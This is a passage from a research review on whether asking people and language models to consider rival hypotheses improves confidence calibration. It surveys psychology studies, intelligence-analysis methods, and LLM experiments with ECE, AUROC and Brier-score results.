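Gore's actual lead was 0.32 points, so the first two groups misremembered their predictions as close to the result. Blaming the difficulty on their own ignorance removed that bias in the third group, but its members remembered their predicted lead as bigger than it was. The lists had an effect once people had another explanation for the difficulty, which supports the account. However, listing twelve ways did not clearly worsen hindsight bias in this study, so it did not reproduce the 2002 backfire.

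Two further studies in the 2007 review are closer to an agent's situation, because they concern forecasts. Four weeks before an exam, students who listed three reasons why they might fail became less confident, but students who listed twelve did not. Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) asked professional market analysts for ways a company's plan might fail. Asking for two made the analysts' forecasts less optimistic, but asking for twelve did not.

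### How far to trust these results

Part of this work is in serious doubt. Lawrence Sanna left the University of Michigan in 2012, several months after another psychologist presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns" in his data, according to Retraction Watch (2012), a website that tracks withdrawn research. His eighth retracted paper was about how the ease of thinking affects judgments of the past. According to the retraction notice, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013), the data were invalid and he alone was responsible.

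The 2002 and 2003 papers were not among Sanna's retracted papers, but the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) that nobody should rely on them. He looked at nine effects from Sanna's unretracted papers, including those two, and found that all were larger than one standard deviation. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of both papers, replied that he saw no reason to doubt that the patterns would replicate, and that the theory predicts the direction of the effects but not their size.

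The wider literature is also divided. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples, and found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. But the same post describes a project that repeated twelve experiments on a large, nationally representative sample, and only the study of assertiveness failed to replicate.

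The claim that writing a long list makes people more biased than writing no list therefore rests largely on papers that are hard to trust. The study of market analysts, which did not involve Sanna, supports the weaker conclusion that asking for two objections can help when asking for twelve does not.

### Difficulty in a language model

A language model has no evident feeling of difficulty, but difficulty can show in its text. A model that runs out of good alternative hypotheses may repeat itself, offer absurd ones or write that little else could explain the evidence. That text is then in its context when it rates its confidence, and may affect the rating. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that phrases of hesitation, such as "wait perhaps" and "double check", were correlated with higher confidence in one reasoning model. This is only a correlation,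 but it is a reason not to assume that a hesitant-sounding model will report lower confidence.

One could test the mechanism by asking a model for two or ten counter-hypotheses and then giving each list to a fresh copy of the model. If ten counter-hypotheses lower the fresh copy's confidence but not the original's, something about writing the list is responsible. Deleting any remarks about difficulty from the original's text would show whether those remarks are the cause. Existing tests do not do this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) by giving the model a recent example, so the model never has to search for one.

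*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) comes closer. In this study, current models gave either one probability or five weighted ones on several kinds of task, including hindsight. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one of those effects was large enough to be meaningful by the study's own standard. In that test, gpt-oss-120b had just been told that an event had happened, and asking it for five estimates made it less sure that the event had happened. The study varied the number of estimates, not the number of rival explanations, so it provides little evidence about difficulty. It does show that asking for more possibilities can make a model doubt something it should be sure of.

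### Lawyers predicting their own cases

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to choose a case that was heading for trial, name the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. Before giving the estimate, 212 of the lawyers had to say why they might fail, while the other 269 did not. The researchers later found out how the cases had ended.

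The lawyers' average confidence was 64.3% in both groups, but they reached their goals in about 57% of cases. In both groups, lawyers who gave estimates above 60% were clearly overconfident. More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than less experienced ones.

The one exception was among lawyers with estimates below 45%, who tended to be underconfident, though those who had given reasons were not significantly so. Mean confidence in that range was 27.8% with reasons and 26.4% without, so the difference in calibration must have come almost entirely from how the cases turned out, not from giving reasons. Only 27 lawyers with reasons were in this range.

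The difficulty of thinking of reasons does not explain the null result very well, because the lawyers did not have to produce long lists. About four in ten of those who gave any reasons gave just one. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the lawyers were anchored on the outcome they wanted, or were too invested in their own cases. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which thinking about a case's weaknesses did reduce bias, but those cases were simulated and assigned to the participants. The content of the lawyers' reasons may also help explain the result. Most concerned the facts, the judge, the jury, the witnesses or the client, and only 3% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

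A model has no client or reputation to protect, but it may have written several paragraphs in a plan's favour before rating it. One could show a model the same plan labelled either as its own or as another system's, ask how it could fail, and compare the confidence ratings with how often the plan works. If the model's confidence falls only when the plan is labelled as another system's, then authorship matters. If its confidence doesn't fall under either label, the model is listing reasons without using them. One could also check whether the model ever names its own mistakes, or only broken tools and unclear instructions.

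### Naming the parts of "something else"

In Tversky and Koehler's support theory, a hypothesis's judged probability is its share of the total support, where support reflects how strong the evidence for a description seems. The theory's central assumption is that a vague description can have less support than its parts have in total, because naming the parts brings neglected possibilities to mind. For example, if an engineer's support is 6 for a faulty cache and 4 for "some other cause", the cache's judged probability is 0.60. If the engineer instead considers "a wrong configuration, a timing fault or anything else" as the alternatives, with supports of 3, 3 and 1, the cache's judged probability falls to 6/13, or 0.46, although the evidence is the same.

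The effect can be large. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites experiments in which students judged the probability of terrorism. The separate probabilities for attacks by Al Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times the probability students gave for terrorism as a whole.

A counter-hypothesis prompt could lower confidence in this way whether or not the favoured hypothesis is wrong. Splitting "faulty cache" into expired entries, wrong keys and a failed purge should raise its estimated probability again, so the result can depend on which side gets the more detailed list.

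Language models could show the same effect without involving feelings, because it concerns how judgments respond to wording. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' probabilities break the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's. But the two systems in the *Beyond Calibration* test erred in opposite directions, so the effect may differ between models. A proper experiment would keep the evidence fixed and split the rival hypotheses, the favoured one, or neither. It would also use questions with known answers, to test whether confidence falls more when the favoured hypothesis is wrong than when it is right.

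Jhang tested a related question by asking for the probabilities of three options that covered every possibility, either together or separately. Asking for them together and then rescaling them to sum to 1 reduced their error in some conditions, but there was no confirmed gain in accuracy.

### Rivals too weak to matter

In six experiments, Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, found that adding implausible alternatives to a list tended to make the favourite seem more likely. By the rules of probability, adding such alternatives can never raise the favourite's chances. Their explanation is that the evidence for the favourite looks stronger by contrast with an implausible alternative than it did on its own.

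The effect showed up reliably when people described likelihood in words or placed bets, but not when they gave numerical probabilities. If the same is true of AI agents, an experiment that records only an agent's stated probability could miss a change in how readily it acts.

Stronger alternatives seem to work better. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which Hirt and colleagues (2004) asked people to imagine a different team winning a basketball division. Imagining another strong team reduced bias more than imagining a weak one, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

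This mechanism seems the most likely of these to affect a language model, because it requires only a weak alternative and a rebuttal. An agent that has to name two other causes of old data might suggest implausible ones, such as a cosmic ray and a visitor's faulty eyesight, dismiss each in a sentence, and then wipe the cache. Its text would read like a successful defence of the original diagnosis.

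To test for this, researchers could give some agents plausible rival hypotheses, others the same number of hopeless ones, and others none, then record both confidence and action. Some agents should also have to write a rebuttal, since that may matter more than the rival itself. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) covers part of this design. It gave reasoning models up to ten distractors per question, and their answers became steadily less certain as the number grew. But it used only hard distractors, which are meant to be tempting, so it did not test the effect of hopeless ones.

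### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a formal procedure for considering alternatives, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis from −2 to 2, then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

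Mandel and colleagues show that this scoring can favor the hypothesis with less support. Suppose one hypothesis strongly fits four pieces of evidence and strongly conflicts with a fifth, so it scores −2. A rival that barely fits anything but conflicts only mildly with one piece scores −1, so it wins. ACH also has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with.

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to be trained in ACH and use it, or to work however they liked. The analysts judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and twelve facts about him, such as his age and languages. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. The tribe at 8% makes up only 5% of the population but fits the facts best, so an analyst who ignored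 population shares would rank it first, at 36%.

The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the control group's. Both groups also gave a category a higher total probability when it was split into its parts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards to obey the rules of probability, then averaging across analysts, cut the mean error by 61%.

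Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. They found that trained analysts skipped some of its steps, and saw signs that it may increase inconsistency and error. An earlier trial, cited by Mandel and colleagues, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but had no effect on analysts.

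These results are stronger evidence against ACH's way of weighing hypotheses than against looking for alternatives. Participants were given the possible tribes in advance, so they didn't have to think of a missing hypothesis. Getting an agent to do that is the main purpose of a counter-hypothesis prompt.

A model that follows ACH's scoring rules would make the same errors, whether or not it has feelings. The tribe problem would be a good way to compare ACH with free reasoning and with an instruction to apply Bayes' rule, because its right answer is known. Jhang's results on problems of this type suggest how the comparison might turn out. Short explicit arithmetic brought models close to zero error, while asking them to weight several candidate estimates raised their average error by 2.75 percentage points.

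In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but only as one of twelve analytic techniques. Fifteen models read 988 cases, including server failures and industrial accidents, with the conclusions removed, and proposed hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once without the techniques and once with them available, and another model judged the results in pairs. With the techniques, ratings rose for nine models and fell for six. Kimi K2.5 won 21% of its comparisons, up from 12%, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 72% to 57%.

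The effect of ACH in this study can't be separated from the effects of the other eleven techniques, and the ratings measured the quality of the hypotheses, not confidence or action. But some models came up with several plausible explanations in their working notes, then left some of them out of their final answers. The same failure could occur with a counter-hypothesis prompt.

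## Experiments that put rival answers in front of a language model

A model that has to come up with its own counter-hypotheses may produce weak ones, or leave the good ones out of its final answer. The simplest way to avoid this is to supply the rivals. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, did this with nine models and three sets of factual questions, citing human experiments by Lord, Mussweiler and their colleagues as inspiration. Each model first answered in its own words and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. It then saw the same question with four options in random order: the correct answer and three distractors (plausible wrong answers) written by GPT-4o-mini.

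The improvement looks very large on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that are hard for most models. Each arrow in the table runs from the result when the model answers in its own words to the result when it is given the four options.

| Model | Share right | ECE | Mean confidence (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
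| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 0.80 → between 0.70 and 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% → 56% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 0.89 → 0.80 |

Chhikara does not report the last column, but the other two allow a rough estimate. If a model is overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, its ECE is about equal to its mean confidence minus its share of right answers, so adding the ECE to the share right gives the mean confidence. (GPT-4o's ECE with options is too small to show which way its errors ran, so only a range is possible.)

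On this estimate, the models' confidence fell by at most ten points, while their accuracy rose by around 40. GPT-4o became almost perfectly calibrated mainly because the task got easier, which raised its accuracy to the level of confidence it already had. This differs from the 1980 experiments, which were meant to correct confidence itself.

The task got easier because the prompt guaranteed that the correct answer was on the list. If GPT-4o had known the answer to 35% of the questions and picked at random from the four options on the rest, it would have scored 51%. It scored 73%, so the options must also have helped it to recognise answers it couldn't recall, or to rule out wrong ones. An agent investigating why a web service returns old data has no list that is sure to contain the true cause, and it has to come up with rival explanations itself. A fairer test would show the model its own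 first answer beside three rivals, with no promise that any of the four is right.

Even with the guarantee, the distractors sometimes led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without the options. On TriviaQA, an easier set, seeing the options led Llama 3.1 8B to correct 119 wrong answers but to miss 57 questions it had previously answered correctly. GPT-4o corrected 48 and missed 8.

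With answer options, GPT-4o's calibration got slightly worse on TriviaQA. Its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083, although its accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence on questions that were already easy, but that can't fully explain the error. If a model is right 95.6% of the time, overconfidence can add at most about 0.045 to its ECE, even if it always reports 100% confidence, so nearly half of the 0.083 must come from underconfidence. The wording of the prompt may contribute to this. In the version without options, one example gives a confidence of 91 that Paris is the capital of France, which could teach a model to report confidence below its accuracy.

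### Asking for several guesses

When the prompt doesn't supply a list of possible answers, the model can write its own. A common method, Top-K, asks for the K most likely answers with a probability for each, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three prompts in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. The first asked for a single answer and a confidence, the second for two guesses, and the third for every possible answer, with probabilities required to sum to 1. On questions without fixed options, the third prompt also included a "None of the above" entry for the probability of any answer the model had not listed.

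The results below are for questions without fixed options. The three numbers in each cell are for one answer, two guesses and the full distribution.

| Model | Share right | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.277, 0.186, 0.100 | 0.679, 0.705, 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.57 | 0.285, 0.242, 0.094 | 0.712, 0.671, 0.731 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.630, 0.570, 0.331 | 0.645, 0.640, 0.681 |

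The models' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence did, mostly in its overall level. With the full distribution, ECE fell by roughly half to two thirds, but AUROC rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, so much of the benefit resembles lowering every confidence score by the same amount. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose more, from 0.648 with one answer to 0.760 with the full distribution. A uniform shift can't explain that gain, because it would leave AUROC unchanged.

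Without "None of the above", the ECE of the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.331 to 0.501 and its AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.597. GPT-4.1's ECE rose only from 0.100 to 0.126. Here too, leaving out a rival answer inflates confidence in the favourite. One more line in an agent's prompt could reserve some probability for causes that are not on its list.

Asking for ranked guesses does not always improve calibration. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), a second study of repeated estimates, cites earlier tests in which asking GPT-4 for four guesses lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on two question sets but raised it on TriviaQA. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B was worse calibrated when asked for a full distribution over answers than when asked for a single confidence. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that asking for confidence or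 a distribution together with the answer may change the reasoning and make the answer worse. Mathematics may be a poor fit because a hard calculation can go wrong in many ways, and listing a few of the resulting numbers gives a model little evidence about whether its own answer is right.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of prompts. Eight models answered questions about X-rays and other medical scans, and the study tried more than eight ways of getting a confidence estimate from them, including step-by-step reasoning and a warning about penalties for mistakes. Only the prompts that asked for several ranked guesses consistently improved calibration.

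Even that improvement was small. On open-ended questions, the ranked guesses lowered the average ECE of the mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.356, while Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, lowered it to 0.042. Platt scaling fits the relationship between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on answers already marked right or wrong, then adjusts new confidence values to match. Anyone with a set of marked answers can therefore correct the level of a model's confidence far more easily than by prompting. But Platt scaling never changes the order of the confidence values, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. A prompt that asks for rivals needs to produce a differential shift, which Platt scaling cannot do.

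In Jhang's own experiment, models read a short everyday scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true, then estimated it again after reading one more sentence that either supported or undercut the statement. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common in all 15 set-ups, by 7 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, it also made the models respond less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. The data set has no true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller response was a mistake. The five estimates also all concerned the same statement, not rival ones. Still, an agent should change its mind when a log file contradicts its diagnosis, and a prompt that makes it less certain at first could also make it slower to do so.

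### Making a case for every answer

A list of guesses can be superficial. Two methods from 2024 made the model argue for each rival answer. Both were tested mainly on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so their designs are more useful now than their scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Assure*, started with an answer the model had already given. For each candidate answer, they told the model that the answer was correct and asked it to explain why. They then showed the model all the explanations together and asked for its best guesses with probabilities. They repeated this last step with the explanations in different orders and averaged the results. The procedure only produced a confidence for the original answer, so it could not improve or worsen the answer itself.

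The method made the model's confidence more informative, which is evidence of a differential shift. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.694 with plain ranked guesses to 0.835. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 0.636 to 0.779.

The experiment also had a control similar to the one Koriat and colleagues used with people. It replaced the justifications for each candidate answer in the final prompt with the same number of ordinary explanations, which the model had written without being told which answer to defend. With this control, AUROC was only 0.787 on CommonsenseQA and 0.671 on SNLI. The benefit therefore came partly from having to argue for the rival answers, not only from the extra writing.

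Two other results are less encouraging for a simple counter-hypothesis prompt. AUROC on SNLI dropped to 0.706 when the researchers did not shuffle the explanations, so the model's results depended on the order of the explanations as well as their content. An agent that writes one list of rivals has them in only one order. With GPT-4, which the researchers tried on the product review data set, the method barely improved on plain ranked guesses (0.810 against 0.808).

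Li and colleagues also came closer than most to measuring a decision. They ranked the answers by confidence and discarded the least confident, up to half of them. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose by around 10% to 30%, depending on the data set. An agent could use the same rule to decide which of its diagnoses to act on, but here the researchers, not the model, applied the cut-off.

In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to improve a model's answers as well as its confidence. Their method, CFMAD, gives each candidate answer to a separate copy of the model, which has to explain why that answer is correct. Each of these copies then replies to a critic, another copy that tries to persuade it that it is wrong. One more copy reads all of the exchanges and picks the final answer.

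On 300 CommonsenseQA questions, CFMAD got 79.3% right, compared with 74.7% for a single answer with step-by-step reasoning and 77.3% for a majority vote over seven such answers. CFMAD beat the vote by six questions and used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It came first on all the data sets tested, so its lead is less likely to be luck, but it beat voting by only two to four points on the main ones.

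The most relevant result is that accuracy fell when the critic was removed and the judge saw only the case for each answer. It fell to 75.0% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as for a single answer, and to 76.3% on CosmosQA, a reading test, below the 78.3% for a single answer. Making a case for every rival therefore did not improve accuracy by itself. GPT-3.5 could write a plausible case for almost any answer, and the judge couldn't identify the sound one until the critic had challenged them all.

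The critic also undermined correct answers. In a separate test with true-or-false claims, it got the copy defending the wrong answer to give way in over 34% of cases and the copy defending the right answer to give way in roughly 24%. The debate is useful because of this ten-point gap, but the 24% suggests that a prompt that just tells a model to doubt itself could make it abandon correct answers. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added more wrong answers to the debate, though they tested this on only 100 questions per data set. This resembles the finding that people do better with two alternatives than with ten. Fang and colleagues think that too many wrong answers confuse the model, which is a simpler explanation than the feeling of difficulty proposed for people.

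Justifying every answer helped in one of the two 2024 methods and did nothing in the other, but these results are compatible because they measured different things. A good case for a rival answer can appropriately lower a model's confidence by showing that the question is closer than it seemed, without showing which answer to switch to. If that also holds for agents, a counter-hypothesis prompt is more likely to help an agent decide when to run a test than to help it find the right cause through further reasoning alone.

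### Rating each rival separately

A model that gives several probabilities in one reply can make them sum to 100% by arithmetic, even if it hasn't weighed the answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, avoid this by asking about each answer in a separate prompt. Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), is close to the procedure Sieck and colleagues used with finance questions.

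The idea behind it is that a model tends to go along with any claim it knows little about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It may give a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the 60% was too high.

DINCO has the model answer a question, generate distractors, and rate every claim separately. It then computes

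normalized confidence = f(c₀) ÷ β, where β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(cᵢ) × uᵢ × kᵢ)

Here f(c₀) is the model's confidence in its own answer and f(cᵢ) is its confidence in distractor i. The weight uᵢ is lower if other distractors imply the same thing, and kᵢ is lower if the distractor doesn't contradict the answer. Both weights come from a small separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

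In the birth-year example, β is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the confidence in 1980 falls to 0.6/1.2 = 0.50. If the model had listed 1990 twice in different words, each version would get a uᵢ of one half, and β would still be 1.2. Without the weights, β would be 1.8 and the confidence would fall to 0.33, even though there was no new rival. If the model had given 1990 only 10%, the total would be 0.7, and the max would set β to 1 and leave the confidence at 0.60. Weak rivals therefore don't lower the confidence here, and the calculation can never raise it.

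The last step averages this number with the share of repeated answers that match the original. If two of five new attempts also give 1980, the final confidence is (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with Qwen3-8B and on SimpleQA with two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main version, f is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, so this version requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

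| Confidence measure | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Several guesses in one reply | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Divided by the total over rivals | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Full DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Dividing by the rivals improved both the level of confidence and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence that considering rivals can produce a differential shift in language models. It works because the totals help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, they were higher on average for questions the model got wrong. The row for several guesses is not perfectly comparable, because there the model wrote its confidence as a number instead of answering yes or no.

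When the researchers left out the weights, the ECE for the divided confidence on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358 and its AUROC fell to 0.778, both worse than using the confidence in the answer alone. An agent could make the same mistake by treating "expired cache entries" as a rival to "faulty cache", and then doubting a diagnosis that the supposed rival supports. A counter-hypothesis prompt should therefore ask for causes that could not be true together with the favoured one, or that would at least need a different repair.

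DINCO changes the confidence in an answer but not the answer itself. It is unclear whether switching to the highest-rated rival would help. In a preliminary test, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions. The researchers did not report whether the most likely answer or the highest-rated one was right more often.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

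An agent that lists rival hypotheses in the middle of a task is still judging a diagnosis it wrote itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, from June 2026, isolates the effect of a model judging its own answer. The researchers took multiple-choice questions and placed each of the four options either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Only the option's apparent author differed between the two cases.

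Six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, by up to about 26% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 percentage points. This is somewhat surprising, given how readily models agree with users. The previous section's failed experiment with lawyers left open whether authorship affects how a model rates a plan, but these results show that it affects how models rate quiz answers.

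Total confidence across the four options should have been 100%, but it was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Presenting the options as the user's therefore removes part of the excess. Dividing each answer's confidence by the total across rival answers, as DINCO does, could remove more.

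The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer to it as the user's before asking for its confidence. This takes no extra work and improved calibration substantially. But the model's extra confidence in its own answers was much the same whether they were right or wrong, so removing it lowers confidence almost uniformly and is unlikely to help an agent tell its good diagnoses from its bad ones. If a study asks for counter-hypotheses in a fresh conversation, confidence may also fall simply because the original answer no longer looks like the model's own. The comparison group therefore needs a fresh conversation too, without the counter-hypotheses.

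### Listing rivals or just asking again

A much simpler way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. Models choose their words with some randomness, so the share of answers that agree can serve as the estimate. This method, called self-consistency, produces rival answers without asking for them when the model is uncertain. Any method that uses extra calls to produce rivals should therefore do better than the same number of repeated attempts.

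| Test | Measure | Repeated sampling | Method with rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | AUROC | 0.707, or 0.818 with written reasoning | 0.835 |
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | Share right | 0.773 | 0.793 |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin, Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.785 | 0.853 with rivals only, 0.879 for full DINCO |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin, GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.729 with rivals only, 0.786 for full DINCO |
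| The same, using only the model's written replies | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.607 with rivals only, 0.605 for full DINCO |

Repeated sampling can miss an error because a model can make the same mistake every time. Fang and colleagues found that in about 40% of GPT-3.5's errors, at least six out of seven attempts gave the same wrong answer. More attempts won't reveal those errors, but a prompt that makes the model consider another answer might. Consistent with this, DINCO with a limit of ten calls was better calibrated on Qwen3-8B than self-consistency with 100 attempts, even though self-consistency used 7.6 times as much computation.

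With GPT-4.1, however, rival answers alone separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than repeated sampling did. DINCO did better only because half of it is repeated sampling. The last row of the table is the least encouraging for anyone who wants to use a prompt. In that test, the researchers used only the model's written output, asking it to list candidate answers and then rate each one with a number, as any user could. This improved ECE (0.161 for full DINCO, against 0.220 for repeated sampling), but its AUROC of about 0.6 was not far above chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly, with an AUROC of 0.697 against 0.748. So the strongest evidence for a differential shift comes from methods that read a model's internal probabilities, and much of the benefit disappears without them.

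Repeated sampling isn't reliable either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement between repeated attempts with stated confidence on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31 and stated confidence at 0.21, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Stated confidence did better when measured by how many errors remained after dropping the least confident answers. Neither was much use on competition mathematics.

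Whether repeated sampling or a single list of ranked guesses uses fewer tokens depends on the length of the answer. Byun and colleagues found that ten short answers to an open-ended question about a scan took 72 tokens in total, while a single list of ranked guesses took 92. Sampling was also better calibrated than stated confidence overall. For an agent, repeating a whole task ten times could take hours, and some actions, such as wiping a cache, can't be repeated for comparison. But the agent could repeat just the diagnosis before it acts, which takes little time. If ten diagnoses include two or three different causes, the agent has a list of rival hypotheses without needing a special prompt. Asking for a counter-hypothesis has the most to add when all ten diagnoses give the same cause, because repetition has then produced no rivals.

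## Telling a model to doubt its answer when it has no new evidence

A list of named rival answers at least gives a model something to compare its own answer with. Many prompts contain only an instruction to consider how the answer could be wrong, with no rival answers, documents or test results. Any improvement then has to come from information the model already had but didn't use the first time.

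### Thirty-seven ways to ask for a forecast

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small changes in a prompt's wording improve forecasts. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5) gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions about events due by the end of December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain Crimea that year and whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week's time. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the 37 other prompts added to it or changed it. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

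The table compares some of these prompts with the control. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Mean distance from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | | 13.4 points |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Imagine success, then failure | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Imagine a different past | −0.004 | 16.2 |
| Review the reasoning for errors | −0.004 | 16.5 |
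| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Update a prior by Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes are statistically significant, and both are for the worse. But the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the others. The margin of error for pros and cons runs from an improvement of about 0.020 to a loss of about 0.002. An improvement of 0.020 would matter, because the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

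The control forecasts were already close to 50%, so there was little confidence to reduce. Listing pros and cons or imagining failure moved the forecasts slightly further from 50%.

The control also asked for no reasoning, while most of the other prompts made the model write something before it answered. Any benefit from listing pros and cons could therefore come from the writing itself. The step-by-step prompt is a better comparison because it asks for reasoning without mentioning alternatives, and it did slightly better than every counter-hypothesis prompt in the table.

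A little algebra helps to separate bolder forecasts from better ones. Let d be the forecast minus 0.5, and let s be +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. Then

(forecast − outcome)² = 0.25 + d² − s × d

The d² term penalises distance from 50%, and the s × d term rewards leaning the right way. The published averages and spreads let us roughly split each change in score between the two terms. The split uses simple averages, which differ from the adjusted figures in the table by about 0.005. The Bayesian prompt worsened the score by 0.025 and raised the d² penalty by 0.027, so bolder forecasts account for all of the decline. With pros and cons, the penalty rose by only 0.003 and the reward for leaning the right way rose by 0.017. With step-by-step reasoning, the penalty rose by 0.017 and the reward by 0.033. Writing out reasons seems to have improved the direction of the forecasts,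 whether or not the model had to argue against itself.

The worst prompt, Propose-Evaluate-Select, resembles a counter-hypothesis prompt because it asks for rival answers and objections to them. It tells the model to "Generate 5 candidate answers to the question, providing reasoning for each", then to weigh their strengths and weaknesses and "select the most promising answer". But the answer to a forecasting question is a probability, so the five candidates are presumably five numbers, such as 30% and 45%, rather than five accounts of what might happen. Choosing one number also discards the disagreement among them. Averaging them would have been safer, since the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. The result is therefore weak evidence against asking for rival hypotheses, but a good reason not to end such a prompt by telling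 the model to pick one answer.

Two of the other prompts also fit the idea poorly. The prompt about a different past asks how the forecast would change if some earlier event had gone differently, which need not produce a rival answer. The prompt about success and failure asks the model to look back from a year in the future, although some of the questions had only a week to run. The model must also tell both stories, much like the "both" group in the 1980 experiments, whose calibration did not significantly improve.

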